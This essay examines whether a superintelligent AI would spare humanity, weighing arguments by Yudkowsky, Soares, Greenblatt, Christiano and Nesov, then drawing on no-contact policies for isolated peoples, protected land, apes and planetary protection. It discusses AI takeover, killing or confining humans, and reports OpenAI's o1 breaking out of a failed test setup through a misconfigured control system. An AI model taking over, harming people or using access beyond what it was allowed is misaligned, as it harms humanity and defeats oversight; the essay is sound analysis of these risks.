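A superintelligence that spared humans as a precaution would be guessing what strangers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, think humans would be safe only with a superintelligence that wanted them to flourish, and they doubt that anyone knows how to build one. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, an index on the website for their book, they name two central points in their replies to hopeful readers, that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. They also use the first point to answer the idea that machines would keep us as data.

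### Conservation as a human taste

In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that a digital civilization would protect humans the way people protect pandas, without expecting anything in return. They call the wish to conserve a "weird contingent drive", meaning that humans happen to have it and a mind with a different history has no particular reason to share it. Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they want, without writing its aims directly, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the result to have strange and complicated desires of its own.

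They also doubt that an AI with something like our wish to conserve would be good for us. Human conservationists favour the animals they like, campaigning for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little notice. Many people would gladly exterminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria, a disease that kills half a million children a year. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the animals' flesh. If biologists could redesign the fly to inject an anaesthetic, or to lay its eggs in plants, few people would insist on keeping it as it is.

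A machine might look at us the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that finds some human state of mind abhorrent and makes a new breed of people without loneliness, or without music. By its own standards, the machine would have preserved and perhaps improved humanity.

The comparison with the screwworm overlooks that people, unlike flies, can object to being redesigned. A keeper that cared about their wishes as well as their existence would have a reason to stop. The argument is therefore strong if the AI values humans as a collector values butterflies, but weaker if it has even a little respect for what humans want.

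### What a reserve would cost

Even a faint wish to keep humans might be enough if it cost almost nothing to satisfy. Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* in 2024 to answer people who say that superintelligences will leave us alone because the solar system is so large. He agrees that the Earth is a tiny part of it. The share of the Sun's light that reaches us is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of the Earth's orbit:

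πR² / 4πd² = (6,371 km)² / (4 × (149.6 million km)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

A civilization that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy by letting sunlight reach the Earth. The table compares this with two smaller reserves, and shows how much each reserve would take from machines that had only the Earth.

| What humans keep | Share of the Sun's output | Share of the sunlight that reaches Earth |
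|---|---|---|
| All the Earth's sunlight | 1 in 2.2 billion | All of it |
| The sunlight on today's farmland | 1 in 23 billion | About 1 in 11 |
| Power for 8 billion bodies, without farms | 1 in 480 trillion | 1 in 220,000 |

The last row uses Yudkowsky's figure of 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts per person. This would be enough only if machines could turn electricity into food without losing any energy, so the power actually needed would be higher.

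A simple gap in the collectors would lose more sunlight than the figure in the first row, because the Sun is much wider than the Earth. If the collectors circled the Sun at Mercury's distance, a hole that let people on Earth see the whole solar disc would release about one part in 73,000 of the Sun's light, and nearly all of it would miss Earth. More collectors farther out could catch the light that missed. Keeping the loss to one part in 2.2 billion would therefore require a more careful design.

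Machines might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun*, an online essay, describes the Sun as by far the largest nearby store of the mass and energy needed to make computers. A civilization that left the Sun alone would then give up the use of a whole star. But it could use the Sun and light the Earth with lamps instead. Perfectly efficient lamps powered by hydrogen fusion for 5 billion years would use only about one part in 46 billion of the Sun's mass. Keeping humans would therefore take far fewer resources if they accepted artificial sunlight than if they insisted on the real Sun.

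A digital civilization that kept humans alive could lose more from the delay to its expansion than from the sunlight they need. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping people alive would probably slow the machines' expansion by less than a month. He thinks they would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A rough calculation supports him. Because the universe is expanding, a civilization that sets out today can never reach galaxies more than about 16.5 billion light years away, and each year of waiting brings that limit about one light year closer. The volume within reach shrinks by about one part in 5.5 billion a year, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 66 billion.

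This assumes a patient machine. If it discounted the future at only 0.001 percent a year, it would lose about one part in 1.2 million from the same month, or 55,000 times as much. Greenblatt lists such impatience among the reasons a slight concern for humans might not save them, but adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal.

### While machines have only the Earth

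A digital civilization would start out on Earth, where the same reserve would take up a far larger share of its resources. Farms and pastures cover about a third of all land, or 6,000 square metres per person. Solar panels covering one person's share and converting a fifth of the sunlight would produce about 240 kilowatts, 2,400 times the power the person's body uses. Machines would presumably fill the deserts first, but a fast-growing civilization might go on to use the farmland.

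Even then, a digital civilization could spare enough land for a reserve of a million people, but the other 7.999 billion would be in danger. If they farmed as we do now, the million would need about 6,000 square kilometres, which is roughly the size of Delaware and one part in 25,000 of the world's land.

However, a border would not protect a reserve from heat. All energy use produces waste heat, and *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) studies how this limits the time a planet with a growing technological civilization stays habitable. If machines on Earth released a tenth as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, or about 600 times humanity's current energy use, the Earth would warm by about 7°C. That figure excludes changes in clouds, ice and water vapour, which would probably add to the warming. If industrial energy use started at today's level and doubled every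 year, it would reach that point in a little over nine years.

Machines could avoid most of this waste heat on Earth by moving their industry into space. According to Discover Magazine's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero*, Balbi and Lingam consider expansion into space one way for a civilization to manage its waste heat. But the machines would first have to build the rockets and factories on Earth, and the heat might not bother them as much as it would us.

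A digital civilization might also burn the biosphere for fuel. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argues that an indifferent AI could harvest both the Sun and living things. The Earth's plants, animals and microbes contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning them all would release roughly as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in a day or two. That is trivial for a civilization that can harvest the Sun, but it is about 30 years' supply for one that has only our power stations.

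Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, answered in a comment on the post that even this would speed the machines up only negligibly. He considers the side effects of rapid industrialization a much more plausible danger than a shell around the Sun. This seems right, because those effects would come first, while the machines still had few resources to spare and humans might still be able to threaten them.

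### Why a low price may not be enough

Yudkowsky's main point is that nobody pays even a low price for something they don't want. The French billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote, and one part in 2.2 billion of that is $77. Arnault will not send you $77 merely because he can afford it. Even if he spent his fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy only about 2.2 billion of them, and a gift to you would probably not be among them.

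Vladimir Nesov disputes the comparison in a discussion of his post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025). He argues that billionaires and governments face more deserving cases than they could ever pay for, whereas humanity is a single, conspicuous cause that a superintelligence could easily support in full. This is a fair criticism of the odds in Yudkowsky's example, but Nesov accepts that his argument applies only to an AI that already gives something to good causes.

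Humans might be able to trade for the sunlight they need. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia gets the same food for 25 hours of work and Sylvania for 45.

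The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians will go on living in Sylvania. It leaves out the possibility that the Freedonians would gain more by taking their land, as Europeans often did in the Americas. After cars arrived, a horse that someone already owned could still do useful work, but often not enough to pay for its hay. Humans would be in the same position if a person's work were worth less to the machines than what they could do with the 240 kilowatts from that person's farmland.

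Yudkowsky argues that even if companies built an easygoing superintelligence that needed few resources and left others alone, they would keep building more AIs. They want systems that solve hard problems, and he thinks training for this rewards persistence. His example is OpenAI's o1. In a 2024 test, OpenAI asked the model to break into a program and retrieve a hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to launch a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text.

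The episode shows that an AI can persist at a task, but not that it would want all the available sunlight. Yudkowsky gives a more general argument that it would. An AI probably has many desires, and if even one of them has no upper limit, more energy would always help the AI satisfy it further. Even a lazy AI might build a tireless one to do its work. This is a reasonable case that some machine would want all the Sun's energy. That machine could still want humans to live, and it would save our daylight if it wanted this enough to give up one part in 2.2 billion of that energy.

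### The dispute over slight concern

Christiano thinks most of the argument should be about that possibility. He guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, so even a very weak preference for or against our survival would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he points out that people spend far more than that on preserving nature, respecting gods they don't believe in, and other things they care about only slightly. He thinks an AI's preferences would probably be messy too, and that there are many ways it could come to care a little about the civilization that created it. He could see lowering the chance of this to 50 percent, but not to 10 percent.

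Soares wrote in the post that making an AI care even a tiny bit about humans, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable and reflects on its aims, is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving AIs the goals we intend. In his replies to Christiano, however, he considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans. He expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, and he counts that as killing us. He also does not rule out that a few humans might end up in an alien zoo, or in a computer made from a spare asteroid. He says he has thought little about which of these is more likely because he cares mainly about whether humanity gets the rest of the universe.

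That difference in priorities explains part of the disagreement. A person who asks whether an AI would kill them usually wants to know what will happen to them and their family. Another commenter objected that people who hear "we will all die" do not think it means "we will live, but somebody else will own the galaxies."

Yudkowsky and Soares develop the point about imitations in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website. They imagine an AI that has picked up millions or billions of preferences from its training data, including one for "free people getting what they want", on which it might spend a billionth of the universe. They expect the AI's other preferences to distort the result, and they stress that having some human values is different from having all of them at a low weight. A superintelligence that shared every human value except the love of novelty,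 for example, might find the best possible day and repeat it forever.

However, an AI's other preferences would distort a reserve only if they concerned what people are like. We want to redesign the screwworm because we also dislike pain, while our fondness for chess is irrelevant. An AI whose other preferences were all about prime numbers and distant galaxies would have no reason to change us. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that AIs learn from human writing and are trained to satisfy people, so they may well form many preferences about humans, some of them unpleasant. This is plausible, but the same training makes it more likely that some of those preferences are kind.

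Greenblatt estimates how likely AIs would be to keep humans alive if they had seized almost all power against their developers' wishes. He calls his estimates speculative. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that such AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it. He gives about a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, so the chance that the AIs would have one and that it would be enough is about 70 percent. He also gives a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motive, one that would lead the AIs to devote more than a thousandth of their resources to keeping humans alive. The table shows his estimates for each way humans might die out.

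| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15 percent |
| AIs that actively want humans dead | 4 percent |
| The takeover itself | 5 percent |

Together these give about a 25 percent chance of extinction, and his expected death toll is about half of all people. A reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Nobody has data that could decide between 85 percent and 15, because nobody has seen what an AI with that much power would want. The two sides disagree about the machines' motives, though they agree on the resources needed to preserve humans.

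They disagree less about the takeover itself, when an AI's slight concern for humans would do little to protect us. Christiano thinks a fairly weak AI might have to kill many people, or threaten to, in order to take over. Such an AI would be risking its whole future, so if it cared about humans only enough to give them a billionth of its resources, that concern would hardly affect its decision.

### Survival without power

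Nesov thinks that if companies continue on their present course, the likely outcome is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives and lives well but never again controls more than a tiny fraction of the available resources.

His reason is that humans treat other species badly when the animals are expensive to preserve or useful. Species die out because saving them is expensive or difficult to organize, and farm animals suffer because people profit from them. A mature superintelligence could preserve humans easily and would have no use for them. To explain how much goodwill it would need, he imagines a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most people would want to save it from dying out if they could do so cheaply and in complete safety. An AI might acquire that much goodwill from human writing, or from developers' half-successful attempts to give it good values, and might keep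 that goodwill if it prevented its values from drifting.

One reader objected that a human reserve depends on a fragile balance, since we would die out if machines valued us slightly less, and they would share power with us if they valued us slightly more. But the range between those points is wide. A civilization that spent a billionth of its resources on us would keep us alive, and one that spent a thousandth, a million times as much, would still hold nearly all the power.

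A more serious objection is that the machines might need the Earth before they had enough resources elsewhere to leave it alone. Nesov concedes that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could store human genetic data and the contents of the internet, then recreate humanity when it was more convenient. He would still count this as preserving humanity's future, but most people would take little comfort in it, because everyone alive today would die.

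He would prefer a long pause to permanent disempowerment. By his figures, about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, and disempowerment would mean giving up nearly all of them to gain superintelligence perhaps a thousand years earlier. He thinks the first AIs as capable as humans might impose a pause themselves, because they too would have reason to fear a superintelligence with the wrong goals. The same reader considered this unlikely and expected such AIs to favour faster progress.

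### Machines are not distant aliens

Nesov points out that a rival species of AIs would be "right here" rather than at an astronomical distance. It would begin with power stations, mines and data centres that humans had built and still needed. To spare us, the AIs would have to stop expanding on the planet where they already were, whereas aliens could spare us by never coming here.

Humans would also be more dangerous to the machines than to aliens. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that the first would find it easier to kill them than to watch them all. Aliens who quarantine a young species act on a similar fear, but they have thousands of years before it reaches them, while humans could build a rival AI nearby within months.

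A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with what the human's body needs. Even if the guards used 10 kilowatts per person, far more than a body needs, the total would be 80 terawatts. That is about one five-trillionth of the Sun's output, but four times what humanity uses today. So the reply works for machines that have spread into space, but Soares's argument is stronger before they have.

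Our survival so far is some evidence of how aliens would treat us, but not of how machines would, because machines have never had the power to take the Earth. Good behaviour by today's AI systems is better evidence about machines, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it reveals little about what the same systems would do with far greater abilities and many more options.

The weakest point of the zoo hypothesis is its assumption that all civilizations share the same motive, but a reserve on Earth may not require that. If one AI took control, nobody else could break its rules, and whether humans had a reserve, and for how long, would depend entirely on that AI's motives.

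Several AIs of similar strength would all have to agree to leave humans alone, since any one of them could overheat the planet or release a deadly virus. If each of 20 AIs independently had a 95 percent chance of leaving humans alone, the chance that all would do so would be only 36 percent. But they could enforce an agreement far more easily than a Galactic Club could, because a signal crosses the Earth in less than a tenth of a second, while the club might take 10,000 years to respond to an offender. A reserve might also need only one supporter, which could offer the other AIs something in exchange for leaving us alone. If each of the 20 independently had a 10 percent chance of caring enough to give up resources for a reserve, the chance that at least one did would be 88 percent.

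These figures depend on the AIs' motives being independent, which is doubtful because companies train their systems in similar ways on largely the same text. If the AIs all shared the same faults, 20 of them would be about as dangerous to us as one.

Competition might prevent any such bargain. Christiano considers war between powerful AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. An AI that slowed its growth by a few days to protect humans would barely reduce what machines as a whole could eventually own, but it might lose its own share to an AI that did not slow down. Soares doubts that such a struggle would last long, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

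### What life in a reserve would be like

Nesov is optimistic about how people in a reserve would fare. He argues that machines with no use for humans would have no reason to overwork or confine them for profit, and could easily do a good job of managing any resources they set aside for us. His argument would fail if the machines kept us to study us, since they would then have a use for us.

Even the Earth's sunlight would be a generous allowance by today's standards. It is about 8,700 times the energy that humanity uses now, although people who wanted forests and farms would have to leave much of it to the plants. But the allowance would not grow. If people could use all of it and their numbers rose by 1 percent a year, the energy available per person would fall to what each person uses today in a little over 900 years. People would then have to limit births or ask the machines for more.

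A digital civilization might refuse to keep a human reserve even if it were very reluctant to kill humans, because reluctance to kill and willingness to share are separate motives. Greenblatt's sceptical reader described an AI that loses 1 unit of value for every living human it kills, gains 10 by giving humans a star, and gains 1,000 by using the star itself. This AI would give up 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people, but it would never give them one star to enjoy, because it values its own use of a star a hundred times as much as theirs.

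Greenblatt distinguishes three levels of generosity by the resources they require. The machines could preserve the whole Earth, keep people alive in shelters while industry boiled the oceans, or scan people's brains and run them as software. He thinks the scans might take about a trillionth of the machines' resources, while preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth. An AI that cared only that humans continued to exist would have some reason to choose the scans. Greenblatt counts the scans as deaths unless the people scanned agreed, or would have agreed after thinking it over.

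Yudkowsky and Soares list other ways in which a machine could care for us badly. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might give each person a separate world and a limited supply of energy, and let all but the most cautious ruin their lives. It might enforce the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or steer our development towards its own odd tastes. They compare even a reserve full of happy people to a terrarium, and would consider it a tragedy if humanity could otherwise have spread among the stars.

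They offer these cases as examples, not predictions. In several, the machine misunderstands people who could tell it so. A superintelligence that asked what we thought of its arrangements, and changed them when we objected, could correct many of its early mistakes, including an outdated moral code. But people with no power could not make it listen, and they would find it hard to complain if it had already altered what they wanted.

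The machines' need for security would limit people's freedom in any case. If the machines feared a rival, they would have to stop people from building advanced computers, and probably watch anyone who knew how. People could still farm, marry, hold elections and write music, but they could not change the rule against building such computers. If the machines found a better use for the land, people's only protection would be the concern that had persuaded the machines to keep them.

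## How humans have treated peoples and species they could overrun

Nobody has seen aliens or a digital civilization deal with a weaker society, so both sides argue from what humans have done. Ball pointed to wilderness areas. Critics can point to the passenger pigeon, which numbered in the billions before North Americans hunted it to extinction, or to Steller's sea cow, which died out within about 27 years after Europeans discovered it in 1741.

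Elon Musk, who founded SpaceX and the AI company xAI, has used humans' treatment of other primates as both a reassurance and a warning about AI. In 2023 he suggested that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would spare humans because we are interesting. Humans could hunt down every chimpanzee, he said, but we are glad they exist and try to protect their habitat. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him as saying a few years earlier that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed those primates into "a very small habitat", and that this was "one possible outcome for us."

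Both remarks fairly describe how chimpanzees live now. To use them in a forecast, we need to know why people held back in some cases and why they stopped holding back. Isolated peoples, protected land and the planets that spacecraft visit are useful cases because a written rule covers each, and there are decades of results to examine.

### No-contact policies

For much of the twentieth century, Brazil sent expeditions to find isolated peoples and draw them into national life. Superinteressante's *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?* describes how some expedition leaders came to realize they were bringing disaster. Isolated peoples had no immunity to ordinary infections such as flu, so half of a people commonly died in the first year after contact, even when the expedition brought doctors.

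Sydney Possuelo, one of the expedition leaders, tried to contact the Arara people in 1981 without losing anyone. According to *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a report by the Indigenous rights campaign group Survival International, he took doctors, nurses, a helicopter and a large stock of medicine, but Arara people still fell ill and died. In 1987 Brazil became the first country to adopt a no-contact policy, and Peru, Bolivia, Colombia and Ecuador later adopted similar ones. Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, Funai, now tracks isolated groups by the traces they leave in the forest and tries to keep intruders out.

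The change came because so many people died after contact. Survival International reports that, of the Indigenous peoples in the Brazilian Amazon that survived contact, three quarters lost more than 80 percent of their population. In India's Andaman Islands, the Great Andamanese numbered almost 7,000 when the British colonized them in the 1850s, and about 50 remain. Survival International is a campaigning organization and chooses cases that support its campaigns, but officials who led the contacts, including Possuelo, described the same results.

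Survival International counts at least 196 isolated groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, lists 114 but has confirmed only 29, according to Superinteressante's *Os últimos povos isolados*. It is studying another 25 and still assessing information about the other 60. Fábio Ribeiro, a former Funai employee who now runs an organization that monitors isolated peoples, says in O Povo's *Brasil lidera número de povos isolados, mas há lacunas na proteção* (2025) that the agency protects a group only once it can prove that people are there. A Funai official acknowledges the backlog but replies that many unconfirmed groups already live inside protected areas.

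Almost all the groups face some threat to their land. The table gives Survival International's figures for the most common dangers.

| Threat | Share of isolated groups |
|---|---|
| Logging | 64 percent |
| Mining | 41 percent |
| Drug trafficking | 32 percent |
| Agribusiness | 23 percent |
| Infrastructure and other large projects | 20 percent |
| Missionaries | 16 percent |

Most people who break the rule against contacting isolated peoples in the Amazon want the forest and would prefer that nobody lived there. Only the missionaries want to meet the inhabitants. In discussions of the zoo hypothesis, by contrast, the worry is that a civilization will break the silence because it wants to talk.

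The law has often been too slow to stop invasions of Indigenous land. The Ituna-Itatá territory in Pará state was under an order restricting its use when invasions surged between 2016 and 2019, and O Povo reports that it became for a time the most deforested Indigenous land in Brazil. Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, confirmed in 1999 that the Kawahiva people lived in Mato Grosso state, but it began marking the boundary of their land only in 2026, according to Brasil 247's *Funai inicia demarcação de terra Kawahiva após espera de quase 30 anos*. In 2005 a prosecutor detained 29 people, including a former governor, on suspicion of involvement in killing Kawahiva, but the case stalled for lack of evidence.

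The Kawahiva territory covers 411,000 hectares, or about one part in 2,000 of Brazil. Setting it aside is a small sacrifice for the country, but nearby loggers and ranchers saw a fortune in its timber and pasture and were willing to fight for it in court and on the ground. Similarly, a human reserve might be a trivial share of everything a digital civilization owned, while the machines closest to it might have the most to gain by taking it.

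### North Sentinel and Great Nicobar

A 1956 Indian regulation, older than Brazil's rule, restricts entry to tribal reserves in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands. Outsiders may not go within five kilometres of North Sentinel Island. According to CTV News' *US tourist arrested for landing on forbidden Indian tribal island*, the restrictions are meant to keep out disease and preserve the way of life of the Sentinelese, who number perhaps 150. The authorities themselves tried many times to contact the Sentinelese, who rejected them, before settling on a policy of "eyes on, hands off".

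The Sentinelese enforce much of their own isolation. They killed two fishermen who drifted ashore in 2006, according to The Boston Globe's *YouTuber is arrested after leaving Diet Coke on isolated tribe’s island*, and John Allen Chau, an American missionary, in 2018. These deaths did not deter Mykhailo Polyakov, an American YouTuber who reached the island in March 2025 after two failed attempts. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Mykhailo Viktorovych Polyakov?* reports that he blew a whistle offshore for an hour, landed for about five minutes, left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke, and took some sand. A fisherman saw him returning, and police arrested him two days later.

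Polyakov could have gone to prison for five years. He served a shorter jail term, paid a fine of 15,000 rupees (about $160) and left India in April 2026, according to The Wave Andaman's *US YouTuber leaves Andaman after serving sentence*. He had to surrender his recordings but kept copies, and that May he published the video he had come to make.

No known epidemic followed his landing, or Chau's, although nobody could count the sick from a boat. One contact can do far more damage. Missionaries approached the Zo'é people of northern Brazil between 1982 and 1987, and the magazine Superinteressante reports that a quarter of the Zo'é died of common illnesses, though the mission calls the magazine's accusations untrue. The risk also grows with repeated landings. If each landing had a one-in-fifty chance of starting an epidemic, fifty landings would have about a 64 percent chance of starting at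 least one, so a rule that stops most visitors may still eventually fail to prevent an epidemic.

North Sentinel has little that the Indian government wants. Great Nicobar, where the mostly uncontacted Shompen live, lies near a major shipping route, and the government plans to build a port, a city and a military base there, although its own 2015 policy warned against a major port on Shompen land. The same 1956 regulation covers both islands, so the comparison suggests that the value of the land influenced the outcome more than the regulation did.

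Neither country's restraint looks like a policy that every powerful agent would choose, because it depended on caring about the deaths. Brazil stopped making contact after learning that contact kills. Settlers had already known this and found the deaths useful. Survival International quotes the anthropologist Alcida Ramos, who wrote in 1979 that epidemics were "efficient instruments for creating empty lands for white occupation."

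Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, protected one man for years because officials thought he had a right to be left alone, not because they were curious about him. He was the last survivor of a people whom attackers had killed, and the agency kept about 80 square kilometres of forest in the state of Rondônia closed for him. He wanted nothing to do with outsiders, and nobody learned his language or even his name before he died in 2022.

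### The call for controlled contact

In *Protecting isolated tribes*, a 2015 editorial in *Science*, the American anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued that leaving isolated peoples alone was failing them. Hill had worked with isolated peoples for nearly 30 years, according to ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*. Walker and Hill pointed out that these groups already have sporadic encounters with outsiders, which expose them to disease when no doctor is present. They recommended that governments instead make planned contact, with food and round-the-clock medical care over a sustained period.

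Walker defended the proposal to VICE News, saying, "People are going extinct while the world watches." In Brazil, Funai published an open letter from 18 experts rejecting the claim that isolation was "not viable in the long term", Griffin reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Survival International (2015) objected that the contacts Walker and Hill offered as evidence of safety had left many people dead.

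The critics have better evidence on the medical part of the dispute. Possuelo's expedition was close to what Walker and Hill recommend, and it failed. Medicine has improved since 1981, but a team would still have to stay for months with people who might scatter into the forest when they fell ill, as the Matis did after their first contact in the 1970s.

The two sides also disagree about what isolated peoples want. According to Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?*, Walker and Hill believe these groups would eagerly accept contact if they were fully informed and knew that nobody was likely to enslave or massacre them. Priscilla Oliveira, a researcher at Survival International, answers that they know about the outside world and choose to avoid it. She is right that they have chosen, but someone can see aeroplanes overhead without knowing that antibiotics exist.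 Outsiders cannot explain antibiotics without making the contact that the group has refused.

Survival International believes that over 90 groups could die out within ten years if current threats continue, which gives some support to Walker and Hill's case for controlled contact. Suppose one of these groups has an even chance of dying out, and that controlled contact would kill a quarter of its members. Leaving the group alone would lose half its members on average. Because the loggers would still be there after contact, contact would save lives overall only if it also reduced the survivors' risk of destruction to below one in three. A government able to do that could usually protect the land without making contact.

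In practice, Brazil's policy toward isolated peoples is milder than either side's slogan suggests. In February 2025, a young man walked out of the forest in the state of Amazonas because he had lost his fire. UOL's *Desmatamento se aproxima de povos isolados na Amazônia brasileira* (2025) reports that Funai gave him food and medical care and helped him return. When its staff later found him struggling, with a woman and a baby, they went in to fish and hunt for the family and brought a health team.

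In November 2026, 15 to 20 isolated Awá approached a Guajajara village in the state of Maranhão. *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026) reports that they asked for food. The Guajajara gave them some, and the Awá went back into the forest. According to dnoticias.pt's *Brasil monta sala de crise após contacto de indígenas isolados* (2026), Brazil's minister for Indigenous peoples said the visit might be a call for help and linked it to invasions of the group's land. Veja's *Por que encontro incomum entre indígenas awás isolados e os guajajaras* notes that the authorities had not confirmed that invaders drove the group out.

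Funai's rule therefore forbids officials to start a relationship but lets them answer a request. The keepers of a human reserve ought to follow a similar rule. Smithsonian Magazine's *Protecting the World’s Last Isolated Communities From Above* describes how Walker studied 29 isolated communities without approaching them, using satellite images to count their huts and measure their gardens. Repeating these counts over the years could show whether a village was shrinking, which would help test his claim that isolation isn't viable.

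### Protected land and great apes

Protected and conserved areas covered 17.6 percent of the world's land and inland waters in 2024, according to the *Protected Planet Report* of the United Nations Environment Programme and the International Union for Conservation of Nature. Governments have agreed to aim for 30 percent by 2030. If a digital civilization set aside the 2024 share for humans, we would keep more than a sixth of the world's land and inland waters.

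*High and Far* (2009), by Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff, found that protected land is typically higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities than other land. When the United States Congress created Yellowstone National Park in 1872, the bill's supporters assured their colleagues that the area was useless for farming. In 1913 Congress let San Francisco dam the Hetch Hetchy valley, inside Yosemite National Park, because the city wanted the water.

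Governments have often weakened protections for land, as they did at Hetch Hetchy. *The Uncertain Future of Protected Lands and Waters* (2019), by Rachel Golden Kroner and colleagues, lists 3,749 decisions by 73 countries to shrink, abolish or weaken protected areas since 1892. These removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Spain, and loosened the rules on another 1.7 million. Industrial extraction and development were behind 62 percent of the decisions. Governments still protect more than 20 million square kilometres of land, so most reserves have kept their legal status. Despite that status, a 2018 study in *Science* found that about a third of protected land was under intense pressure from roads, farms, towns and other heavy uses.

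Musk's apes are a harder test because people are unusually fond of them. Every country where they live restricts killing them, and international rules ban most trade in them. The table shows how four populations have fared.

| Population | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain gorillas in the Virunga Mountains | 1981–2016 | From 254 to 604 |
| Grauer's gorillas in eastern Congo | 1995–2015 | From about 16,900 to 3,800 |
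| Western chimpanzees | 1990–2014 | Down about 80 percent |
| Bornean orangutans | 1999–2015 | Down by almost 150,000 |

A later survey raised the estimate for Grauer's gorillas to about 6,800, but the population had still fallen steeply. They lived in a war zone with deposits of coltan, an ore used in electronics, and miners and militiamen hunted them for food. On Borneo, loggers and palm oil companies cleared the forest, and people killed many orangutans in the forest that remained, though hardly anyone wanted the gorillas or orangutans to disappear.

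The Virunga mountain gorillas recovered because people interfered with them constantly. In *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (2011), Martha Robbins and colleagues compared groups that rangers visited every day with groups that had only ordinary protection. The rangers kept poachers away, and vets removed snares and treated disease. The groups visited daily grew by about 4 percent a year, while the others shrank by 0.7 percent. Over 40 years, those rates would multiply one population by about five and reduce the other by a quarter. These gorillas would have fared badly in Ball's perfect sanctuary, where the animals never notice their keepers.

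Money also gives Rwanda's government a reason to protect its gorillas, whether or not it feels any affection for them. Foreign visitors pay $1,500 for an hour with the animals. But that income still depends on human sentiment, because visitors pay only because they find gorillas moving. Machines that did not share that sentiment would have no market for such visits, and so would lack this reason to preserve humans.

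After scientists lost interest in American laboratory chimpanzees, public sympathy got most of the animals out of the laboratories. In the 1980s the government paid to breed chimpanzees for AIDS research, but they seldom became ill from the virus and proved to be poor models of the disease. Killing them would have been cheaper than keeping them for decades, but Congress passed a law in 2000 to fund their retirement because many Americans felt they had earned it. By 2011 an expert committee had judged most biomedical research on chimpanzees unnecessary.

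Apes breed so slowly that one violator of their protection can do lasting harm. An orangutan typically has one infant every seven or eight years. Fewer than 800 Tapanuli orangutans survive, all in the Batang Toru forests of northern Sumatra, and researchers estimate that losing more than 1 percent of the adults a year would eventually drive them extinct. That is fewer than eight animals, a loss that a single group of hunters or a badly placed mine could easily cause.

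### Microbes on other planets

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping spacecraft from carrying life between worlds. It is closer to the zoo hypothesis than the other records are, because the weaker party, if it exists, is alien. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned that microbes on spacecraft could ruin the search for life elsewhere. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds, and an international scientific committee, COSPAR, recommends detailed limits.

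A Mars lander that is not looking for life may carry at most 300,000 bacterial spores. For missions to Jupiter's moon Europa, engineers must show that the chance of contaminating its ocean is below 1 in 10,000. NASA baked its two Viking landers at more than 110°C for over a day before sending them to Mars in 1975. By a common estimate, planetary protection took up about a tenth of the project's budget of roughly $1 billion. NASA later steered the Galileo probe into Jupiter and Cassini into Saturn so that neither could crash into a moon that might have life.

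Many agents could share the motives behind planetary protection. Scientists wanted uncontaminated evidence, and everybody wanted to protect the Earth from anything a returning spacecraft might bring back. The official policy rests mainly on these concerns for science and safety. Carl Sagan added a moral reason in *Cosmos* (1980), arguing that if there is life on Mars, the planet belongs to the Martians, "even if the Martians are only microbes."

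Self-interest explains much of the expense. The Viking landers were looking for life, so microbes from Earth could have caused a false result and wasted the mission. Galileo and Cassini were nearly out of fuel when NASA destroyed them. These are good examples of agents holding back for their own reasons, but the agents gave up little they wanted.

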